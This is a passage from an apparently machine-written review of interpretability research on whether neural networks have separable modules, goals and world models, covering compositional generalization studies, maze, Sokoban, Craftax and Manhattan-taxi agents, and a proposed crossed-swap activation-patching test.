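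The ablations matter because masks could find subnetworks that did one job and not the other even in untrained networks. Removing these subnetworks from an untrained image network reduced its performance to guessing on everything, and removing them from an untrained language model often had the opposite of the expected effect. In three of the six cases for one type of trained image network, the overall pattern didn't differ significantly from the pattern in untrained networks.

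Lepori and colleagues also made choices that favored finding modularity. They trained their networks without dropout because dropout, which switches off random units during training, makes networks more resistant to ablation. For each trained network and rule, they tried up to 24 mask settings and chose the one for which ablation had the most selective effect on validation examples. They reused these settings for the untrained networks instead of searching again, so the comparison somewhat favors the trained ones. Their results are good evidence that some trained networks contain separable subroutines, but not that a typical way of dividing up such a network would reveal them.

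BERT's subnetworks were more consistently separable when it started from weights pretrained on general text. In one pretrained model, the masks for the subject's grammatical number kept only about 8,600 of 12.8 million weights. Pretraining had no clear benefit for images. Pretraining may help language models because grammatical number matters in many sentences, so a part that detects it is useful beyond the experimenters' task.

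Lepori and colleagues regard the relation between such subnetworks and compositional generalization as an open question, and they didn't test their networks on held-out combinations. They also point out that even a system with separate representations of shape and color may label a blue circle red if it assigns a very low probability to blue and a very high one to red.

### Whether modularity predicts generalization

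*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, listed on the site of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, measures both properties in the same networks. It proposes a Compositional Modularity Index, which uses activation patching to measure how consistently a network's internal state responds when one component of the input changes. For example, changing "jump" to "walk" might have the same effect inside the network whether the next word is "twice" or "thrice".

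The researchers measured the index in four types of transformer, one of them designed to be modular. They used the benchmarks SCAN and COGS. In COGS, networks translate English sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers had scored 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of COGS sentence. The difficulty is therefore in the new combinations.

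The correlation between the index and accuracy on new combinations was 0.94, with *p* < 10⁻⁶. The abstract doesn't give the number of data points, but by the standard test, a correlation of 0.94 needs at least 14 to be that significant. Four architectures and two benchmarks make only eight pairs, so some points must share both an architecture and a benchmark, perhaps because they come from repeated training runs. Such points aren't fully independent, so the evidence may be weaker than the *p*-value implies.

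If the modular transformer has a higher modularity index and generalizes better, its architecture may have caused both. A more informative test would compare networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. If the networks with a higher index also generalized better, the link would be harder to attribute to architecture.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also prove that if a network's index on the training data is at least *M*₀, its additional error on new combinations is at most a constant times 1 − *M*₀, plus statistical terms. A high index therefore guarantees little additional error, but the converse doesn't hold. They show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, so it can't be improved much in general, but a particular network with a low index could still generalize perfectly.

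A consistent response does not always come from a separate part, either. In the arrow network, changing goal 1 to goal 3 moves the summed arrow by the same amount under every shift. The network could therefore score well on an index of this kind even though no part of its summed arrow represents only the goal.

### When training misses the tidy solution

Even if modular solutions generalize best, training may not find them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) took one of the evolved picture-drawing networks that Kumar and colleagues had studied, kept its wiring, randomized its weights and trained it again. The network recovered some of its original organization, such as symmetric features, but not all.

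Repeatedly removing neurons that behaved almost exactly like others in the same layer, and then continuing training, improved the results of ordinary networks. In one case, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more orderly features. Three standard methods of removing weights didn't have this effect, even when they left the same number, so it also matters which weights remain.

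A vision-language model judged whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull, after a slight change to each of the network's nonzero weights. The network's score is the fraction of those weights for which the picture still showed the subject. With the other settings fixed, the score peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture, and was lower in shallower and deeper networks.

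This score measures modularity indirectly, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes whether or not it belongs to a useful part. The researchers acknowledge that the score is imperfect, but found that it agreed with their visual comparisons of the networks.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. For a picture that needs *P* basic parts and a network with *L* layers of *W* neurons, they argue that the fraction of solutions that are compositional is at most

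*W*! / ((*W* − *P*)! *W*^(*P*(*L* − 1))).

With two parts and three layers, this upper limit is 0.9% for 10 neurons per layer and about 0.01% for 100, so tidy solutions become rarer as networks get wider. The paper states that the limit falls to zero for any network with at least two layers, but under the formula, the limit for exactly two layers rises toward 1 as the network widens. The paper also uses the formula to argue that nearly all solutions are compositional at the best width and depth, but an upper limit can't show that, since the true fraction could be much lower.

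The experiments support the claim that training often misses tidy solutions, at least in small networks that draw pictures. They don't show how this affects generalization, because these networks, like Kumar and colleagues', weren't tested on held-out combinations. When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw three pictures, its orderly features disappeared, so giving a network more tasks isn't enough to make it modular. But unlike the tasks in a goal–environment grid, the pictures weren't made by recombining a common set of parts.

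### One adder for numbers and variables

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) point out in *Circuit Compositions* that most studies of this kind can't detect reuse because they look for the circuit behind one task at a time. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found a clear example of reuse in a network that also generalized to new combinations.

Researchers trained a small transformer on problems such as "*c* = 1, *b* = 17, *a* = 42, *b* + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. The network had to look up *b* and add 17 to 19. The researchers held out about 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers from training, whether the numbers appeared directly or through variables. If they held out 1 + 3, they also held out *c* + 3 whenever *c* was 1. Certain variables also never appeared on one side of the plus sign during training. The network got 99.4% of the held-out number pairs right and 99.6% of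 the problems with variables in new positions.

The network did this in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number picks up a tag for its variable, so 17 gets the tag for *b*. The position where the answer will appear picks up the tags of the variables to be added.
2. In the second layer, the answer position uses matching tags to find the right numbers. If the problem gives a number directly, it attends to that number instead.
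3. The final block of neurons receives the sum of two vectors, one for each number, and computes the answer.

To check whether the last step was the same with and without variables, Exoo and colleagues compared the network's state just before the final block on different problems. The states for 3 + 4 were almost identical whether the problem gave the numbers directly or through variables, and much less similar for sums of different numbers. They also gave the final block the two vectors, bypassing the lookup, and it added 99.94% of the 3,481 possible pairs correctly, making about two mistakes. Trained probes could predict the network's answer from its activity after that block, but not from its activity before it.

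The lookup and the addition are separable in both directions. Early in training, the network could add numbers almost perfectly but couldn't yet look up variables. Damaging the final block can't affect the lookup, because the lookup happens before that block. This evidence supports the same conclusion as a standard double dissociation would, although one half comes from an earlier stage of training and the other from the order of the layers.

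Exoo and colleagues' design made reuse easier than it was in Csordás and colleagues' networks. The network could add in only one block of neurons, because Exoo and colleagues had removed the first layer's block. Its attention mechanism could also bring a number from anywhere in the problem to that block, which addresses the difficulty of moving information around. Csordás and colleagues had doubted that attention would solve this problem in general. To compute *a* × *b* × *c*, for example, a transformer has to do the second multiplication in a later layer than the first, so it can't use the same weights for both. Exoo and colleagues' problems need only one addition.

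Learning the adder first may also have made the network more likely to reuse it. Exoo and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the network, that once the adder is in place, a training step mainly strengthens the matching of variable tags. It is easier to bring the right numbers to an existing adder than to learn a new one. Generalization to unfamiliar pairs also required training on about a quarter of all number pairs, and problems with two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as problems with none.

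They analyzed the mechanism in detail in only one training run, though a second run went through similar stages. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) provide evidence in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* that such parts can be useful for control. They used ablations to confirm which parts of a small transformer performed a compositional task, then edited its activity to change its behavior in predictable ways.

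The modules in Exoo and colleagues' network are divided by operation, looking up and adding, rather than by number. The network sums the two numbers' vectors before they reach the adder, much as the arrow network sums its arrows. If the first number were a goal and the second a shift, an experimenter could still change either one before that sum, but the adder would have no separate goal part to edit. The network has real modules and generalizes to new combinations, but its modules don't correspond to the factors being combined.

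### Whether networks that generalize are more modular

The evidence suggests that networks that generalize to new combinations are often modular inside, at least when they are small transformers trained on artificial tasks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found a strong correlation between modularity and generalization, and Exoo and colleagues traced successful generalization to a reused part of the network. Networks that lacked reusable parts for SCAN's commands belong to families that fail on SCAN's new combinations. But these studies cover few architectures, and Lepori and colleagues, who report the clearest results about modules in larger networks, did not test generalization.

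Some networks generalize to new combinations without a separate module for each factor, including the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues traced in detail. That example is enough to refute the claim that such generalization requires separate parts for each factor throughout the network.

It is harder to show that a network generalizes without any modules, because masks and patches can find only the parts researchers think to look for. Testing for a different subroutine might reveal a module the first search missed. The best candidates for generalizing without modules are probably networks that nobody has explained, such as Zhong and colleagues' transformers that added perfectly without arranging their numbers in circles. Researchers don't yet know whether those networks have separable parts.

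## Tests for separate goals and world models inside trained agents

The networks in those tests mostly did sums, translated commands or judged pictures. They didn't have to reach goals by acting in an environment, so researchers couldn't look for a goal in one part and a world model in another. Researchers have since looked inside several agents that might be divided this way, and inside a model that gives taxi directions. Even when designers build part of this division into an agent, its goal and its knowledge aren't completely separate.

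### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, designed agents for cases where the rewards change but the environment keeps working the same way. Their method lists the features of each step that could matter to some goal, such as picking up a red object. A goal is then a list of weights, *w*, that gives the reward for each feature. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

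*Q*(*s*, *a*) = ψ(*s*, *a*) · *w*,

where ψ is a list of predictions, called successor features, of how much of each feature the agent will go on to collect. The dot means multiplying each prediction by its weight and adding up the results. The goal seems to be entirely in *w*, so an engineer could replace *w* and keep ψ.

The earlier choice between two rooms shows why this isn't enough. In the left room, the agent can take either a red object or a blue one, and the right room has a green object. Suppose the agent learned its predictions under preference A, which gives 3 for red and 2 for green, so it goes left and takes the red object. With the features in the order red, blue, green, ψ is (1, 0, 0) for going left and (0, 0, 1) for going right. An engineer then replaces *w* with preference B, which gives 3 for blue and 2 for green. The agent now calculates a value of 0 for going left and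 2 for going right, so it goes right and misses the blue object.

The prediction that going left leads to a red object was correct only while the agent kept choosing red. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that successor features depend on the agent's policy as well as on the environment. The agent learned that policy for an earlier goal, so ψ still reflects the old goal after the engineer replaces *w*.

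Barreto and colleagues address this by storing successor features for several policies. To value each action, the agent uses whichever stored policy has the highest expected reward under the new goal. If it also has a policy that takes the blue object, going left is worth 3 under preference B, and the agent chooses correctly. It also chooses correctly when both preferences apply, because going left is then worth 3 and going right is worth 4. Barreto and colleagues prove guarantees about how well such an agent will do on a new goal without further learning.

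But storing more policies also means storing the same facts about the environment more times. The engineer can replace the goal in one place, but if someone bricks up the door on the left, the predictions for every stored policy need correcting, much as the dial agent's lookup table needed a separate correction for each goal.

### A maze agent and its cheese

Ordinary training doesn't provide even a separate *w*. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the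 cheese. The agent therefore seems to have at least two competing goals, which is closer to Carlsmith's messy agent than to one with a single goal slot.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activity that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers picked 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was, then replaced their activity with activity from a different maze. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

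If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure would be zero. The first figure needn't be close to 100%, because the same move can lead toward both the old and new locations. But it includes every change of action, even those that don't lead toward the new location.

The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value, which often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored these edits by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of making each of ten correct moves scores 0.7, though it makes all ten only about 3% of the time. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese worked better, so other parts of the network probably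 track the cheese too.

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representing a goal, but the location of the cheese is also a fact about the maze. An edit that sends the agent to an empty square may have given it either a new goal or false information about where the cheese is, and the agent would take the same route in both cases.

Another of their experiments suggests that the network's representation is at least partly about location. They measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in one maze, then subtracted that difference from its activity in another maze. The agent ignored the cheese in the second maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. Subtracting a general representation of wanting cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was.

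A better test would use an agent that can fetch either cheese or a coin on request. If an edit changed its goal from cheese to the coin, the agent should head for the coin wherever the coin was.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent has no built-in world model. For each square of the board, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's internal activity than when given the board alone, so the agent had computed something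 about its future moves.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made similar edits with random vectors.

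| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random vectors, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a similar network plans. They found 59 channels that hold future routes. Erasing these channels' memory of earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

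The weights that connect these channels contain part of a world model. Pushing a box right moves it one square right, so the weights extend a planned push to the right by one square. Plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, and negative activity at obstacles cuts back routes that don't work. After the researchers made the weights 1.4 times stronger, the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, could solve a 40 × 40 level.

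These weights are close to a world-model component, because the network uses the same ones for plans all over the board. But the weights that continue a route straight are larger than those that turn it. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret this as a preference for turning only when the agent can't go straight. The same weights therefore encode both how boxes move and which routes the agent favors.

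These studies can't show whether the agent has a separate goal, because the goal is the same in every level. A few channels mark the targets, but a target's location, like the cheese's, is information about the level. Changing the agent's plan is also different from changing its goal. An engineer who writes in a new route has to work it out herself and do so again for the next level, whereas an agent with a new goal would work out the routes itself.

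Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of both studies, said on the podcast AXRP that training puts less pressure on an agent to plan in a simple maze than in Sokoban, because the maze agent can often head up and to the right and correct its mistakes later. He argued that Sokoban selects strongly for an agent with the one goal of solving the level. Even so, he thought it highly likely that most trained networks contain several mechanisms rather than pursuing one goal coherently.

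### Transplanting a goal

Bush's later blog post, *Searching for Goals*, describes his search for goals inside an agent that could pursue more of them. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, plays Craftax, a game where it must survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. Linear probes could predict what the agent was trying to do from its internal activity, but they did no better than probes trained on the raw observations. When Bush used the probes' vectors to steer the agent toward other goals, it didn't pursue them.

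He concluded that the agent doesn't seem to represent its goals explicitly. The results from the readers alone don't establish this, because an agent could represent a goal internally even if the goal was obvious from its observations. The failure of steering is better evidence, but the steering attempts tested only representations that linear readers can find.

Bush then made copies of the agent and trained each one further with a different reward, such as a reward only for killing cows. He took the weights that had changed most in each copy and transplanted them into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make the original do as well as the copy at the copy's goal.

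This looks like changing the contents of a goal slot, but the weights seemed to be tied to particular goals. Bush didn't find a common set of weights that he could set to any goal, so he had to train a copy on each new goal before transplanting weights from it. He suggests that the extra training may only have strengthened existing habits, such as those useful for gathering coal, and calls the results inconclusive. The small number of weights may partly reflect his training method, which penalized changes to the weights.

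### Taxi routes and a map of Manhattan

Unlike the agents so far, the transformers that Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* received a stated goal. Each model received a starting intersection and a destination intersection in Manhattan and had to produce turn-by-turn directions. The researchers trained separate models on shortest routes, approximately shortest routes and random walks. They tested the models on combinations of starting point and destination that weren't in the training data, but the city stayed the same.

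The models gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of the new pairs. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But the models did much worse when tested on whether they accepted the same continuations after different routes to the same intersection. Two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination can legally continue in the same ways, however they got there. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the random-walk model's directions, it included streets that pointed in impossible directions and streets that passed over others.

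They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Chance of a forced detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of routes of that length have no detour. The first model's 66% is roughly what you would expect if almost any detour ruined the route.

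Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's current location from the model's activity at least 90% of the time. Linear probes predicted which intersection a turn would lead to with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

To check that the model uses this information, the researchers edited its representation of the taxi's position, changing it from one intersection next to the destination to another where a different turn was correct. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the researchers used the representations of random intersections instead.

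The model gave bad directions mainly because it represented the taxi's position incorrectly. Its representations of different intersections overlap, so when the signal for the current position is weak, the representation can match the wrong intersection. These errors were most common when the taxi had already made many turns but was still far from its destination, which was very rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal after every turn, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

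*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test to avoid a similar confusion. It used pairs of intersections that didn't require longer planning than the training routes did, so that planning failures wouldn't be mistaken for errors in the map.

### A compass that depends on the map

Beckmann and colleagues also found what they call a goal compass, a two-dimensional part of the model's activity that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed the compass, the share of routes that reached a destination 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns were still legal. Removing a random two-dimensional part did not change how many routes reached their destination.

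This is good evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for following streets and for heading toward its destination, but it is only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be to damage the street-following mechanism without affecting the one for heading toward the destination. That may not be possible, because the direction to a destination depends on where the taxi is.

For the same reason, the compass isn't a goal slot. If the destination is north of one taxi, copying that taxi's compass reading to a taxi elsewhere in the city will send the second taxi north, even if the destination is in another direction. The destination also affects how the model represents the taxi's position. When Beckmann and colleagues replaced a nearby destination with a distant one and changed nothing else, the position signal weakened in 86.5% of cases. They caution that distance may not be the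 only reason, since the new destination also made the route already taken less typical.

The models trained on shortest routes also had a working compass, but a much weaker map. In the model that found the true shortest route 97% of the time, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and their probes predicted where a turn would lead with only 23.5% accuracy. An earlier probe, trained by Vafa and colleagues, identified the current intersection in 91% of test examples, but that average may give more weight to busy intersections. A model can evidently do very well on new pairs of starting points and destinations without a good map of the whole city.

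This is consistent with the proof that a broadly competent agent's choices reveal a world model, because the shortest-route model is good at only one kind of goal and usually fails after a detour. It also has to work out the taxi's position from its earlier turns, while the original proof assumes that the agent can see which state it is in.

The random-walk model's choices implied a bad map even though its internal activity contained a good one. An agent can therefore have the information and still be incompetent, although a competent enough agent is guaranteed to have it.

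### Using what a model knows for a new task

A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models can use what they have learned for new tasks, as they should if their knowledge is a separate part. For games such as Othello, the researchers gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, then trained the model a little further on a few examples. If the model treats the board as the state of the game, it should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

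The models did poorly, tending to group Othello boards by their legal next moves rather than by the positions of the pieces. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict the orbits of planets accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between data sets.

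The taxi model also groups intersections by which turns are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found that 91% of its representations of intersections were closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns. But the model could still distinguish the intersections within each group, so this grouping doesn't rule out an accurate map. Failure on a new task also doesn't show that a model lacks the necessary information, because a little extra training may not be enough for it to learn to use that information. But such a failure does suggest that the information isn't in a part that other tasks can easily share.

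The 2024 study found a similar gap in large language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about how three people were seated. But it scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it accepts the same further clues after different sets of clues that leave the same seatings possible. The test used only GPT-4's answers, so it can't show whether the model represented the seating correctly inside. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

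### A crossed-swap test

A stricter test would use activation patching on two runs of the same agent with different goals and different environments. The experimenter copies only the activations that seem to represent the goal from the first run into the second, and checks whether the agent pursues the first goal in the second environment. In a separate trial, she copies only the activations that seem to represent the environment, and the agent should then pursue the second goal as if it were in the first environment.

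With the dial, suppose the first run has goal 2 and shift 0, and the second has goal 0 and shift 2. The agent should press button 2 in both. If the experimenter copies only the goal into the second run, the agent has goal 2 and shift 2, so it should press button 4. If she copies only the shift, it has goal 0 and shift 0, so it should press button 0. Both of these pairings are on the diagonal, which the agent didn't see in training. If the copied activity carries both the goal and the shift, or neither, the agent will still press button 2.

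The arrow network fails this test at its summed arrow, but both swaps work before it adds the arrows. A result therefore applies only to the place tested in the network, so the experimenter needs to find out how far past the input both swaps keep working.

Besides the usual controls for patching, a researcher should copy the goal part from a run with the same goal but a different environment, which shouldn't change the agent's behavior. She should also choose the parts using some pairings of goal and environment and test them on others.

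The following success rates are invented to show what three kinds of dial agent might do:

| Agent (invented figures) | Held-out pairings without a swap | Goal swap | Environment swap | Control: goal part from a run with the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 96% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Partly separable | 96% | 88% | 41% | 78% |
| Entangled | 96% | 6% | 5% | 9% |

The agents do equally well without a swap, so ordinary testing wouldn't distinguish them. In the partly separable agent, the experimenter can usually replace the goal, but replacing the environment often fails. The control also shows that this agent's goal part carries some information about the environment. In the entangled agent, the copied activity carries both the goal and the shift, so the agent usually presses the button that was right in the run the activity came from, and therefore does worse than the 20% expected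 from guessing.

None of these studies carried out the full test. Mini and colleagues copied activity between mazes, but their agent had only one object to fetch. Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's position while keeping its destination, and separately changed the direction of its compass, but they used only Manhattan.

An agent that passes a swap test may still not store its general knowledge separately from its goals, because the swap tests how the agent represents its current environment, and much of what it knows about environments is in its weights. In the dial example, an experimenter could change the meaning of one label, retrain the agent with that label under a single goal, and then test it under the other four. An agent with a separate copy of its knowledge for each goal will probably keep making mistakes under those four.

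Swaps are also harder to carry out in agents that can look back at earlier information. The taxi model works out its current position partly from its representations of previous positions. When Beckmann and colleagues erased these on routes of 27 to 34 turns, their accuracy in identifying the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. A language-model agent can similarly refer back to a goal stated in its instructions. If an experimenter changes only the latest representation of the goal, the agent may recover the original from an earlier one, and the swap will fail even if the goal is separable.
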